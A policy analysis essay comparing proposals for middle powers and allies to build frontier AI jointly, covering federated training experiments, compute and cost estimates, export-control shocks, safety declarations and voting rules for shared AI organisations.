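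In the AI Alliance's *Project Tapestry · Workshop Report* (2026), each partner receives a copy of a shared base model and trains it further on its own data. The partner can send back the resulting changes to the weights without sending the data. A central team reviews the changes, merges them into the base and sends out the new version. In the simplest kind of merge, if training in India raised one weight from 0.50 to 0.56 and training in Australia raised it to 0.52, the new shared value would be the average, 0.54. Partners can also make versions that they own and never share.

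The designers call their main principle "anti-capture", meaning that a partner who contributes should not lose the model because somebody else changed strategy. They would rather ensure this through the architecture than rely on contracts. A partner that already has the weights can keep using them after a dispute, but it would still depend on the central team to accept its changes and send the next version, so the rules for that team matter a great deal. The workshop left governance, funding and legal form for later, and the work groups on the AI Alliance's *Project Tapestry* technical site are still provisional.

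The AI Alliance's *Project Tapestry* (2026) reported first results on 1 September. Two experiments covered four sites in India, Australia and the United States. In one, India's government-backed BharatGen trained a model jointly with Monash University in Australia. Training data stayed at each site, and work continued when a partner lost its connection. But when the researchers halved the number of merges and kept total training the same, the result was about a third worse. This is a problem for a distributed project, because frequent merging needs the fast connections that a single data centre provides.

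Because the Indian site had more chips and a better network, it finished processing its data first and merged only a couple of updates from Australia. In a larger consortium, rich members might likewise learn little from poor ones, which would weaken the claim that everybody's data improves the common model.

The experiments also included attempts to adapt models to particular cultures. Extra training changed how a model answered surveys about values but didn't significantly change its behaviour in open-ended use. This matters for the flag-carrier idea, since a national version has little point if it behaves much like everyone else's. A month later, the AI Alliance's press release *Project Tapestry expands sovereign artificial intelligence network to Vietnam and India* (2026) said the teams had demonstrated cultural alignment, without mentioning the result for open-ended use. The release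 also reports that Vietnam intends to collaborate on a national model, which is not a commitment to fund one.

Tapestry plans to begin with another developer's open model and to train a small one from scratch by the end of 2026. Work at the frontier might start in summer 2027 if the partners can find enough compute, data and money.

### OpenEuroLLM's first year

OpenEuroLLM is the kind of research consortium that Tan and colleagues expect to have little effect on the market. Its 20 partners from European research, business and public supercomputing aim to build open models for the EU's official languages and others. Charles University in Prague coordinates the project and AMD Silo AI co-leads it, according to ELLIS Institute Tübingen's *OpenEuroLLM first year progress and next steps*. Tan and colleagues cite Silo AI as an example of foreign capture, yet it is now helping to lead a flagship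 European project under its American owner.

By March 2026, OpenEuroLLM (2026) had helped release small reference models for various languages. Each model has 2 billion weights and was trained on 100 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). OpenEuroLLM had also trained models of the same size on 4 trillion tokens to find the best mixture of languages. Each of these larger runs took about 5 × 10²² FLOP, by a common rule of thumb of six operations per weight per token. That is roughly a four-hundredth of Belfield's estimate for GPT-4. According to Tübingen AI Center's *OpenEuroLLM*, the consortium has also created a multilingual synthetic dataset and a shared catalogue of training data, which researchers can use on several European supercomputers without duplicating it.

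This is useful groundwork, and the project always intended to train larger models later. It fits Tan and colleagues' prediction that consortia produce research rather than products, but one year is too short to test that prediction. A separate project with a similar name has already gone further. *EuroLLM-22B* (2026) presents an open model with 22 billion weights that covers all 24 official EU languages and 11 others, and reports results competitive with models of similar size. European researchers can evidently build a respectable mid-sized model without a company like Airbus. But Tan and colleagues complain that too few people use such models, and good benchmark scores don't show that more people will.

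## A partnership of middle powers without the United States

Twenty-nine researchers and policy experts argued in November 2025 that countries other than the United States and China could build frontier models if they worked together. Their paper, *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025), proposes a research and development partnership of "AI bridge powers", its name for middle powers. Charles Martinet of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative led the drafting. The other authors include Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and Holger Hoos, the chair of CAIRNE.

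The Blueprint says middle powers face a choice between dependency and weakness. A country that adopts American or Chinese AI depends on the supplier, who could copy sensitive data, hold back the best features, raise prices or end the service. The developer's values would also shape every application that runs on the model. Private firms can change suppliers, but citizens can't choose a different tax office or health service if theirs relies on a foreign model. A country that does without foreign AI avoids these problems but risks falling behind economically and militarily.

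The choice is less stark in practice, because a country can use American models for routine work and keep weaker ones under its own control for sensitive tasks. How much it loses by using weaker models depends on the gap between the best model and the next best. If the gap is small, depending on American models is mostly a nuisance, and a joint frontier project is an expensive way to avoid it.

Abecassis and colleagues adapt a comparison from the Airbus proposal to rate the partnership against importing closed models, adopting open ones and supporting national champions. Only the partnership rates well on all three criteria of competitiveness, sovereignty and cost. Its ratings are somewhat generous because they are based on a plan, whereas the other options have already been tried.

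### Compute, talent and data in common

The economic argument for pooling applies more to training a model than to running it. A companion article, *Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?*, compares training a model to writing a book and running it to printing copies. Writing costs the same however many people read the book, while printing costs grow with the number of readers. If a training run costs $2.8 billion, the Blueprint's projection for 2027, ten equal partners would each pay $280 million, plus the cost of running the model for their own populations.

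The partnership would also pool researchers. Abecassis and colleagues report that 87 of the 100 most-cited researchers in machine learning either come from or work in countries other than the United States and China, and suggest that an inspiring project could "call home" many of them. The count would include a French researcher who has spent 20 years in California, so it is weak evidence of how many would move. Good salaries, a large computing cluster and a responsible purpose would presumably attract some of them.

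Most training data is already on the public internet, so pooling would mainly help members share the high cost of paying experts to label and correct examples. Members could also add data held by their governments and industries.

The Blueprint suggests having a few core facilities, fewer than the number of members, to bring enough talented people together. Computing centres elsewhere could contribute through federated learning, in which data stays at each site. France's national computing agency and the University of Bristol are working on this approach. However, Project Tapestry's first results show that the model performs worse when sites merge their work less often.

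Members could contribute money, chips, data or staff, and their licensing rights and access would depend on how much they gave. Abecassis and colleagues cite CERN's proportional contributions as a model, but CERN does not give bigger contributors more votes or better access to results. Matching rights to contributions is closer to the F-35 programme. It would encourage rich members to pay more, but someone would have to decide how to compare the value of different contributions, such as computing time and a hospital database.

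The Blueprint leaves most other decisions to the founders. It doesn't name the members, set a budget or give a voting rule, although it says appointed managers should be able to act quickly under the supervision of member states. The founders would also choose how to release the models, by licensing them, running them centrally and giving members access, publishing the weights, or combining these methods. The Blueprint assumes licensing only for illustration. This flexibility might attract signatories, but a government can't tell from the Blueprint whether it would get the copy of the model that would protect it from being cut off.

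### Would the members have enough chips?

The Blueprint counts 1,079,000 H100 equivalents in the United States in October 2025, 231,000 in China and 79,000 in the rest of the G7. The American total is almost 14 times that of its six G7 allies combined.

Even 79,000 chips would be enough to train a model with much more compute than GPT-4 used, but no government could assemble them because they are in different countries and already have other users. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and a developer might get 40% of that in a training run. If all 79,000 chips worked together for 100 days, they would perform 79,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴ × 8.64 million seconds, or about 2.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP, roughly 14 times Belfield's estimate for GPT-4.

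The EU's planned AI gigafactories would be a much better base. When Abecassis and colleagues wrote, the EU intended to have five by 2027, each with more than 100,000 advanced chips. The table compares them with other clusters. The lower estimates for gigafactories and EFAI count each chip as one H100, and the upper estimates count it as a newer B200, equivalent to about 2.25 H100s. For Colossus 2, the lower estimate uses Belfield's ratio of chips to electricity, and the upper uses Juijn and colleagues'.

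| Cluster or group | Known size | H100 equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| EFAI's planned chip time | 100 million hours a year | 11,400–26,000 |
| G7 without the United States, October 2025 | Known clusters | 79,000 |
| One planned EU gigafactory | 100,000 chips | 100,000–225,000 |
| Five planned EU gigafactories | 500,000 chips | 500,000–1.1 million |
| Colossus 2, September 2026 | 946 megawatts | 0.9–1.4 million |
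| United States, October 2025 | Known clusters | 1,079,000 |

All five gigafactories together would therefore have at most about as much compute as one American data centre that was already running in September 2026. On the same assumptions, a single gigafactory could perform between 3.5 × 10²⁶ and 7.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days, and five could perform at most 3.9 × 10²⁷.

If the largest training runs grew at a constant yearly rate from 2023 to reach Belfield's projected 10,000-fold increase by 2030, the largest run in 2027 would use about 3.9 × 10²⁷ FLOP. The five gigafactories could only just match that if they had the better chips and spent more than three months on that run alone, working as a single cluster. One gigafactory would need between 500 and 1,100 days.

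Funding is also a problem. Juijn and colleagues' prices for chips, connections and buildings add up to about €61,000 per B200 chip, so 500,000 chips would cost about €31 billion, while the EU's programme is worth a little over €20 billion. Cheaper chips or more private money could close the gap, but the programme has no obvious surplus to pay for a frontier laboratory.

Abecassis and colleagues project these costs for the leading developers:

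| | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One leading training run | $1.1 billion | $2.8 billion | $6.6 billion |
| Hardware for one leading cluster | $5.7 billion | $10.8 billion | $20.6 billion |

A partnership that bought a leading cluster in each of the three years would spend about $37 billion on hardware, which a group of rich countries could afford. That is 5% of the roughly $725 billion that four American companies planned to invest in 2026 alone.

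The Blueprint's projections already look much too low. At Juijn and colleagues' prices, the chips and connections for a cluster the size of Colossus 2 would cost about €29 billion, five times the Blueprint's figure for 2026 and more than its figure for 2028. This estimate assumes that Colossus 2 is full of similar chips bought at 2024 prices, so it could easily be wrong by a third. The Blueprint extends past trends from a single starting point for each series. In its notes, it warns readers to treat the results with caution and mentions that Amodei expected training runs costing $5–10 billion by 2026.

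The chip counts come from Epoch AI's database, which includes only clusters that Epoch knows about. They are more than a year old, and the industry has since built single sites as large as the total they give for the United States. The G7 figure omits potential members such as South Korea, Australia and the Netherlands, but it may include machines in Europe or Japan that American companies own. The ratio of 14 to one is therefore only a rough guide, though no plausible correction would bring the two sides close to parity.

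A more basic problem is that the chips are American designs. The Blueprint acknowledges this in its notes and assumes that the United States will keep selling the chips. Washington could restrict chip exports as easily as it restricted models, so the partnership would be vulnerable to an embargo until it had trained its models, and again whenever it needed new hardware. Chips the partnership already had would keep working, so its position would still be better than depending on remote access.

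Abecassis and colleagues don't expect the partnership to match American spending. They would focus instead on new algorithms and on reliability, where they think companies are underinvesting, and like Juijn and colleagues they cite DeepSeek as an encouraging example. This approach could produce very useful models, but it is a weaker basis for catching up, because a better algorithm also helps competitors with ten times as many chips unless the partnership can keep it secret. The planned compute seems enough for a good model somewhat behind the frontier. Staying at the frontier would take far more, and the Blueprint says "significantly more investments are probably required".

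### The suspension of Fable 5

When the Blueprint appeared, the danger that a foreign government would cut off access was still hypothetical, and the paper illustrated it with failures of cloud services. The American order of June 2026 against Mythos and Fable made the danger real. As Winter-Levy and colleagues recount, the order came less than two weeks after Anthropic announced that it was extending Mythos access to governments and institutions in 15 partner countries.

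Within days of the order, the policy writer Anton Leicht described it more broadly, as a shutdown of Fable 5, then the leading model. In *The Moonshot* (Leicht 2026), he writes that the administration was concerned about domestic cybersecurity and used export controls because they were the strongest tool available at short notice. He thinks it didn't seriously consider the effect on allies, who were "mere collateral damage". If he is right, the decision had nothing to do with allies' behaviour, so they have less reason to hope that good relations will protect them.

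The restrictions showed that access can disappear without warning, even for governments that had only just received it. They also weakened one objection to a middle-power project, that a reliable ally would always sell the same thing for less. Washington later lifted them, so they don't show that it intends to keep the best models for itself. According to Boursorama's *Huit géants industriels européens s'engagent sur des projets* (2026), Ursula von der Leyen said in Paris on 2 December that both the United States and China had restricted access to advanced technology over the past year, and that Europe should invest where dependence was most dangerous.

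### Leicht's full-scale alternative

Leicht had been sceptical of middle-power frontier projects, and he still prefers close cooperation with American developers. But the suspension led him to describe what a serious attempt would involve. His case assumes that the best models will give their owners a decisive economic and military advantage, that allies can't rely on the United States to share them, and that the present method of building ever larger models will keep working. Anyone who accepts all three premises should want their own frontier model, whatever it costs.

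The third premise puts him at odds with the Blueprint, because if scale is what matters, a partnership that bets on cheaper methods will fail. He dismisses anything short of competing "on what we know to work" as "sovereignty theatre". He complains that European institutions announce grand ambitions and then fund small research programmes that would deliver results only after the Americans had deployed superintelligence. EFAI, which came six months later, fits that description fairly well.

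In a podcast interview, according to Reed's summary, Leicht put the cost at roughly $500 billion over four years, plus about $100 billion for every six months of delay. If the delay began with his essay in June, the cost had reached $600 billion by December. The original estimate works out to $125 billion a year. The four American companies plan to invest an average of about $181 billion each in 2026, so Leicht's project would spend about as much as one of the smaller investors among them. That makes his estimate more believable than the Blueprint's as the cost of competing with them, though much of the companies' spending pays for serving customers rather than for training.

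Governments could find the money if they considered it a matter of survival. The EU, Canada and Australia together produce roughly $25 trillion a year, so $125 billion would be about 0.5% of their output. The whole $500 billion is less than the EU borrowed jointly during the pandemic. But governments would have to keep paying for years before they knew whether the model was any good, and Leicht worries about keeping voters' support as well as about the engineering.

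He thinks only a bloc of liberal democracies could manage it. Europe has the largest economy and budget among the candidates but lacks a frontier laboratory and enough compute. He describes what the other countries could contribute much as Belfield does, but adds Australia as an attractive place for data centres.

He thinks the most likely founders are the EU, Canada and Australia. He doubts that Britain, Japan or South Korea would reliably join, because they depend on Washington for security. The invitation to them would stay open, though he suggests that countries joining later might get less favorable terms. Without them, the coalition would be more cohesive but would have much less expertise in chips and AI research.

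Leicht expects the United States to resist, perhaps by linking AI to trade or military cooperation. It could also offer one member a private deal, such as huge investments in data centres and an exemption from export controls for Britain. Britain might well accept, which would leave its partners short of researchers. Leicht therefore proposes that members commit most of their money, staff and infrastructure in advance, in a way they can't easily reverse.

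That would deter defection only if the resources were out of the defector's reach. A government can't take back cash it has handed over, but researchers can resign, and a host state can always regain control of a data centre on its territory. The commitment would also make governments more reluctant to join. Under Belfield's plan, allies could decide after each generation of chips whether to continue, which would make them more willing to join but do less to deter defection.

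The coalition would need a frontier laboratory. In March 2026, after the US government's attack on Anthropic, Leicht asked in *Can You Poach A Frontier Lab?* whether other democracies could offer American developers better conditions. Recruiting an existing laboratory might save the coalition years, but it would also give Washington a strong reason to intervene. The laboratory could hardly take its American data centres with it, and the US government might use export controls to stop it from taking its model weights.

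Leicht says readers can treat his essay either as a plan or as proof that the idea is absurd, and according to Reed, he doubts the project will happen. Replying in *The Future's Not Set*, guywj praises the essay but warns that it could become an argument for doing nothing. If only a $500 billion project counts, a government that can't afford one has an excuse not to try anything smaller.

Whether a smaller project is worthwhile depends on what members need a model for. A model a year behind the best could keep hospitals and tax offices running through a suspension like the one in June, but it would be much less useful against an attacker with a Mythos-level model. Abecassis and colleagues say that even a failed attempt would have some value, because it would leave members with researchers, datasets and infrastructure. But they also say that only models competitive with the frontier would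 reduce dependency and weakness.

### Would something cheaper work?

Most other recent studies of middle powers are more cautious about trying to match the United States. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (September 2026) holds that no middle power can match the United States or China alone, but that together they can preserve "meaningful technological agency". That is a more modest aim than building a frontier model of their own, since a group of countries could preserve some choice by bargaining and sharing infrastructure.

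Winter-Levy and colleagues think the right strategy depends on how fast AI improves and how large the "frontier premium" will be, meaning the gap between the best systems and open or otherwise cheap alternatives. They think nobody can yet predict either. In their "Chokepoint World", AI improves quickly, the gap grows, and the United States has the ability and the motive to restrict the best models. If progress is slow and the gap small, a country could do better by concentrating on adoption. They advise governments to look for strategies that work in several of these futures and not to wait for certainty, citing Taiwan, whose investment in semiconductors succeeded because it came early.

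*Capability club*, written for the European Council on Foreign Relations just before the February 2026 AI summit in India, is more favourable to building models. It recommends that middle powers first secure access to frontier AI. It argues that sovereign models are a safer route than a special relationship with Washington, and notes that the United States had already used its technological dominance to demand trade and regulatory concessions from Britain.

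Even so, ECFR recommends a club rather than a single project. Members would run joint research programmes on unconventional methods, such as AI for robots. The EU would let other members use its gigafactories if they paid a reasonable share and opened their own machines, such as Britain's AI Research Resource, to Europeans. Governments could start this with ordinary agreements and lose little if a partner left. But nobody in the club would be responsible for producing a model, so members might share a lot of chip time without producing a replacement for Fable.

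#### Guaranteed access

An access agreement is the cheapest alternative. Leicht prefers a version in which the United States builds the frontier models and allies supply components, advanced manufacturing and data centres in return for access. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, he says that American laboratories want partnerships with established foreign industries because they need finance, data and help delivering what they have promised. Chatham House similarly presents the United Arab Emirates, the first foreign partner in the American Stargate data-centre programme, as a country that chose to align with the United States from a position of strength.

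These deals give American companies a financial reason to lobby against a cut-off, but they can't prevent one. Anthropic had agreed to serve 15 countries, and a government order overrode that agreement within two weeks. A promise from the US government would offer more protection, but Leicht thinks no economic incentive truly binds the present administration. The most useful guarantee would be physical, such as a copy of the model that runs inside the ally's borders, but American companies and security agencies would be reluctant to provide that.

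#### Bargaining over chips

Allies could instead make themselves hard to replace, which Winter-Levy and colleagues consider valuable in almost every scenario and most valuable in the worst ones. The obvious candidate for a source of such leverage is the Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML.

In *Challenges to Chokepoints*, Dylan tested this idea by interviewing former senior American and Dutch officials about their countries' negotiations over export controls. ASML should have been the most favourable case, but he concludes that it gave the Netherlands little leverage on its own. A few interviews about one negotiation can't settle the question, particularly since the Dutch were deciding whether to restrict sales to China, not trying to obtain an AI model. But the result suggests that a country can own a chokepoint without being able to use it. A Dutch embargo against the United States would hurt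 ASML and invite retaliation from a country the Netherlands relies on for defence.

The threat could be more credible if the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea made it together. They would share the consequences, and Washington would find it harder to punish one of them or to find another supplier. But Leicht expects Japan and South Korea to stay close to the United States, and the Netherlands has so far worked mainly through the EU, so the countries with the most leverage may be among the least willing to use it.

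#### Following with open models

A country could also wait for somebody else to publish a good open model. The Blueprint says open models trail closed ones by about three months in certain abilities and, in its general comparison of strategies, by more than six months. Most businesses could tolerate either delay.

More recent scores suggest that the gap between closed and open models is still large. On the index run by the testing company Artificial Analysis, the best closed model in late September 2026, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 58. SiliconANGLE's *Xiaomi introduces Mimo-V2.6 series open-source AI model family* (2026) reports the developer's claim of 46.3 for the best open model, about 20% lower. Nobody can reliably convert this difference in points into months of lag, and the gap on a particular task may be much larger or smaller than the gap on the index, which combines many tests.

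The three leading open models in Xiaomi's comparison all come from Chinese companies, so a country that followed this strategy would need Beijing to allow the next version to be published, though it could keep using the weights it had already downloaded. Abecassis and colleagues add that open licences can forbid some uses, including military ones, and that governments will probably stop companies from publishing models once the models become dangerous enough. Countries following the strategy would then have only old models at the time when the most advanced ones were most valuable.

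Middle powers could pay for their own project to copy frontier advances a few months late and release the resulting models openly. This would be much cheaper than leading, but Leicht doubts that Washington would tolerate it. He argues in the 80,000 Hours interview that if open models reliably arrived four months after closed ones, American agencies would have only four months to prepare defences before terrorists and hostile states had each new ability. American companies would have the same four months to sell a model before a free one undercut it. A project that kept its weights private and served only its members would avoid the first problem and reduce the second, and it might be the most realistic version of the Blueprint.

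### What governments have agreed

Political rhetoric in 2026 has been very favourable to a middle-power partnership. In January, Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, told the World Economic Forum in Davos that the American-led order was breaking down and urged middle powers to unite against coercion. The middle powers' first big joint statement on frontier AI, however, was about safety.

On 21 September, Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* at the UN General Assembly. The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* counts 20 countries and the EU among its original supporters, and another country had joined by the next day. The supporters want companies to test models before deployment and give independent evaluators access, and they want governments to share reports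 of serious incidents. They also ask UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards, verify compliance and convene governments when AI crosses certain thresholds. As Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) points out, the statement is not binding and doesn't define those thresholds.

The leaders of Canada and Australia and the president of the European Commission signed the statement. Britain didn't, and apparently neither did Japan or South Korea, since The Straits Times describes Singapore as the only Asian signatory (evidently not counting the United Arab Emirates or Kazakhstan). This split matches Leicht's guess about which countries would act without Washington, but it is weak evidence. Signing a statement requires little of a government, and France, which would be essential to any European project, wasn't on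 the list either.

France hosted the next declaration, the Paris call of 9 November. Its signatories agreed to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format and create a shared public repository, according to the Prime Minister of Canada. The companies accepted some independent testing and promised to shut systems down when things go wrong, but BetaKit notes that it isn't clear how anyone would enforce this. Google and Meta did not sign.

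ECFR had expected the reverse order. It thought middle powers should begin with joint development because most of them, including Japan and India, had little interest in regulating AI together. The summer's accidents and warnings evidently changed some governments' priorities. Calling for testing also costs much less than paying for a computing cluster.

Canada and the EU came closer to joint development on 30 October, when they launched an "Alliance for the Future" in Montréal. The European Council's *Joint Statement* (2026) promises joint work on the technologies behind AI, including sovereign cloud and computing infrastructure, data, models and software. Of the plans governments have announced, this is the closest to Leicht's core coalition, but it takes up part of one paragraph in a long statement that also covers gas exports and the Arctic. Von der Leyen said other like-minded partners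 could join.

The alliance has already met some of the resistance that Leicht predicted. According to Arab News' *Carney, top EU official push Canada associate membership, wider alliance*, Trump suggested that Canada's closer relationship with the EU could be a "hostile act" and threatened tariffs on Europe if he considered it unfriendly. A $500 billion project to end dependence on American AI would presumably provoke him more than this trade and security arrangement did.

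The United States is also offering allies a potential alternative, its supply-chain initiative Pax Silica. The initiative has grown to 24 members, and 35 countries have endorsed a related statement on the opportunities of AI, according to Sentinel Assam's *US-Led PaxSilica Alliance Expands to 24 Countries, Strengthens Global AI Cooperation*. Its projects are small so far, such as $50 million to help Panama introduce an AI logistics platform. But joining will be an easy choice for many governments because they can take part without spending hundreds of billions of dollars or annoying the United States.

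In December, Europe added the EFAI laboratory and a set of industrial deals. Libnanews reports that the consortium behind EFAI will be open to other states, so it could in principle grow into a wider partnership. The founders haven't said which sites will supply the computing time, and the laboratory will struggle to run very large experiments unless it can use many chips in one place. At the same Paris summit, Mistral and ASML agreed to develop European computing capacity for advanced models, Boursorama reports, and the Commission is working on a fund that could buy stakes in AI and chip companies. Those plans would give Europe more of what it needs to train a frontier model, but no government has yet promised to pay for the training.

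## Who owns, who pays and who votes

The proposals for developing advanced AI jointly differ in how much they settle, and several leave ownership and voting to later negotiations.

| Proposal | Members | Owner | Money and compute | Voting rule | Leaving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner's US-led project | United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, NATO and other democratic allies | Not specified; perhaps a joint venture of companies and the US government | Congress pays for chips and power; data centres in the United States | Not specified | Not specified |
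| Amodei's entente | Democracies | AI companies | AI companies; allies help to guard the chip supply chain | None, as there is no joint laboratory | Not specified |
| Belfield's partnership | United States, European and Asian allies, Canada, Australia, AI and chip companies | Not specified | Governments, companies and investors; main clusters in the United States | United States decides after consulting | Allies may withdraw; what they keep is not specified |
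| Forethought's AGI organisation | Nine founders; others may join | The organisation owns the models; the United States holds 52% of its equity, the other founders 15% | Members pay in proportion to equity; half the compute in the United States | Votes follow equity; two-thirds for major decisions, with six of nine founders in one version | Not specified |
| MAGIC, by Hausenloy and colleagues | Any country | Not specified | Member states; amounts not specified | Not specified | Not specified |
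| CERN for AI, by Petropoulos and colleagues | EU and EEA countries, Britain, Switzerland, Canada | Members as shareholders; shares not specified | EU budget, governments and companies; European sites | Partly by investment; weighted supermajority for major decisions | Expulsion for leaks or obstruction; voluntary exit not specified |
| Brundage's merger | A growing group of countries and companies | Not specified | Members pool compute and staff | More parties must agree as stakes rise; details not specified | Not specified |
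| Airbus for AI, by Tan and colleagues | About ten middle powers | Not specified; national entities own the versions they adapt | Governments and laboratories, later customers | Not specified | Not specified |
| Blueprint, by Abecassis and colleagues | Middle powers, not named | Not specified | Members give money, chips, data or staff | Not specified | Not specified |
| Leicht's coalition | EU, Canada and Australia first | Not specified | Members; about $500 billion over four years | Not specified | Difficult by design, as members commit resources in advance |
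| Bostrom's open global investment | Investors anywhere | Shareholders | Mostly private investors, with governments free to buy shares | Votes follow shares, which may carry different numbers of votes | Sell the shares |

The proposals give the least attention to how a member would leave. Belfield relies on the option to withdraw because allies would have no votes under his proposal, but an ally that withdrew would leave its money behind in American data centres. MacAskill modelled much of Forethought's AGI organisation on Intelsat, but did not include the clause that let a member leave on three months' notice. An AGI treaty with such a clause would need to specify whether the organisation buys back the departing member's shares, at what price, and whether that member can keep using the models.

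Leaving is also a much stronger threat for a large member than for a small one. Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026) recounts how the major trading powers created the World Trade Organization in 1995. Some members of the earlier trade agreement, GATT, disliked the new terms, so the major powers left GATT and signed a new treaty. The others had to follow or lose their trading rights with them. The United States could do something similar to an AI organisation after losing an important vote. (The overview is an informal review, based partly on conversations with language models, so its finer details are less reliable than its general picture.)

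### A company that anyone can buy into

Most of the proposals would create a new organisation. Nick Bostrom's 2025 working paper, *Open global investment as a governance model for AGI*, instead proposes building on existing companies and selling their shares as widely as possible. Investors around the world would share the profits and some of the control, and governments would regulate the technology. Bostrom thinks the present situation already roughly resembles this, so his proposal is partly an argument against nationalising the companies.

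Bostrom's fullest example is a single "AGI Corp", a publicly traded company based in the United States. The government could help it get far ahead by subsidizing it, restricting its competitors and allowing it to buy them. Bostrom takes no position on whether one such company would be better than several competing ones.

Profit and control would be separated by having several classes of share. In his illustration, all shares earn the same profit, but a Class A share has one vote, a Class B share ten and a Class C share 1,000. Anyone could buy Class A. The other classes might be only for citizens of countries that accept common rules on responsible AI, with Class C reserved for the founding parties. Suppose the company issues a million shares:

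| Class | Shares | Share of profits | Votes | Share of votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 900,000 | 90% | 900,000 | 7.6% |
| B | 90,000 | 9% | 900,000 | 7.6% |
| C | 10,000 | 1% | 10,000,000 | 84.7% |

The holders of 1% of the shares would control the company, and everyone else would receive 99% of the profits. Bostrom would prefer both control and profits to be widely spread, but the mechanism doesn't guarantee this. Alphabet and Meta already sell shares to the public while a few people keep control.

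The company would have to obey its home country's laws. Washington could vet its staff, ban a product or stop it from developing more advanced models until it met safety standards. In return, Washington would promise not to nationalise the company, impose special taxes on it or force foreigners to sell their shares. The company and the government would therefore both have to agree to a release, which Bostrom sees as a kind of double veto.

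Investors would need some reason to believe those promises. Bostrom looks to oil and mining companies, which guard against government seizure of their assets by using foreign holding companies and inviting powerful local families to invest. AGI Corp could likewise keep some of its intellectual property and data centres abroad, and Congress could write the government's promises into law or a treaty. The most important protection would be having enough rich and influential shareholders, in America and elsewhere, who would lobby hard against a seizure. Bostrom would also let rival powers such as China invest, perhaps up to 20% for any one country, to give them less reason to race or sabotage the project.

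#### Why it might suit short timelines

If AGI is only a few years away, governments may not have time to negotiate a treaty, build an organisation and raise hundreds of billions of dollars. Shareholding avoids these steps because company law and property rights already exist, private investors can supply the money, and governments that want a stake can use pension or sovereign wealth funds. Even partial progress helps, since each additional foreign shareholder benefits if the company succeeds. A treaty could strengthen the arrangement later.

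Bostrom also expects AI to change too quickly for ordinary regulation once it starts to improve itself, leaving executives to make many decisions on their own judgement. He therefore suggests regular meetings with senior officials, government representatives inside the company or a permanent oversight board. This seems sensible, but closer involvement would also make it easier for the government to take over the company. Bostrom acknowledges that shareholders would then need extra protection.

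#### What shares would not protect

Foreign shareholders would still depend heavily on the host state. American authorities can already block a foreign investment on security grounds, cap foreign ownership or restrict foreign investors' votes and access to information. They would be most tempted to do so when the company became most powerful. Shares also don't guarantee access to the product. A foreign government that had owned part of Anthropic in June 2026 would have kept its claim on the profits but lost access to Mythos.

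Bostrom concedes that owning shares in the company is certainly not enough to make America's rivals abandon their own projects today, though it might reduce their urgency. The company would pay most of its taxes in the United States, which gives other countries a reason to prefer an intergovernmental organisation.

Companies may not want to list their shares, because they would have to disclose information that could help competitors, and activist investors might push them to put profit before safety. Bostrom suggests giving the founders extra votes, or listing a holding company that owns part of the developer. Both would let more people share the profits but do little to spread control.

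Whether shareholding would be fair depends on the alternative. Bostrom uses the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is 0 if everyone owns the same amount and 1 if one person owns everything. He estimates that global share ownership has a coefficient of 0.90 to 0.92. A project owned only by the United States would have a coefficient of 0.96, even if every American had an equal stake. The same method gives MacAskill's organisation about 0.80 before it sells the 23% of equity meant for later investors, and about 0.60 if non-founding countries buy all of it. These two figures assume that each country's stake belongs equally to its citizens and that the reserved 10% goes to countries outside the founding group. Shareholding therefore looks slightly fairer than nationalisation but considerably less fair than a joint project that reserves shares for poor countries.

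Another objection is that early investors and founders, who some critics think have made the world more dangerous, would keep an enormous windfall. Bostrom has replied that governments shouldn't retroactively confiscate what people earned under the existing rules, but could tax extraordinary gains at higher rates. Higher taxes would reduce the windfall, but the founders could still keep control through their special shares.

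### One release under four rules

Suppose MacAskill's nine founders must decide whether to publish a model's weights. The United States and three allies are in favour, and the other five are against. The eight allies split 15% of the equity equally, so each owns 1.875%, and only the nine founders have voting shares so far. For the company, suppose the nine governments have the same stakes and private investors own the remaining 33%.

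| Rule | Support | Requirement | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| One state, one vote | 4 of 9 states | 5 states | Blocked |
| Intelsat-style, without founders' consent | 57.6 of 67 votes, or 86% | Two-thirds of votes | Released |
| Intelsat-style, with founders' consent | 86% of votes, but 4 of 9 founders | Two-thirds of votes and 6 founders | Blocked |
| US decision after consultation | United States | United States | Released |
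| Company with one vote per share | 57.6% of votes | A majority | Released, if the directors follow the majority |

The same five allies can stop an irreversible release if the clause on founders' consent counts states, because they are a majority. If it counts votes, they can only object, because they have only 14% of the founders' votes. Intelsat's original rule, which required 12.5 points more than the largest member's votes, would also have protected them, since the three allies in favour have only 5.6 points. To reach that margin with these stakes, the United States would need seven of its eight allies.

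In a company, shareholders usually elect the directors and leave decisions about products to them. The American side's 57.6% would be enough to choose directors who favoured release. But if the allied governments held special shares with ten votes each, and all other shares carried one, the side in favour would have 46% of the votes, its opponents 40% and private investors 14%. Neither side would have a majority, so private investors, who have no public responsibilities, would decide whether to publish the weights.

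If the eight allies wanted to publish and the United States didn't, release would pass 8–1 under a one-state, one-vote rule. The Intelsat-style and consultation rules would block it, as would the company with equal votes per share. In the company that gave allies ten votes per share, they would win with 64% of the vote, but the United States could still forbid the release under American law. A host state's legal power can therefore matter more than its votes, and it also has physical control of the machines.

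### Should votes follow money?

Weighted voting makes it easier to attract the countries a project most needs. A government that pays for half of a trillion-dollar project is unlikely to accept the same vote as one that pays for a hundredth. CERN can give its members equal votes because it has no valuable products for them to fight over.

Weighted voting is fairly unusual. Forethought cites a dataset by the political scientists Blake and Payton, which covers almost 300 organisations founded between 1944 and 2005. About 45% used majority voting with equal votes, 35% unanimity and 20% weighted voting. The most common users of weighted voting are development banks and organisations that regulate trade in a commodity. Their work is narrow, and members can agree to base votes on a measure such as capital or exports. An AGI project would also affect security and politics, where money is a poor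 measure of what a country stands to lose.

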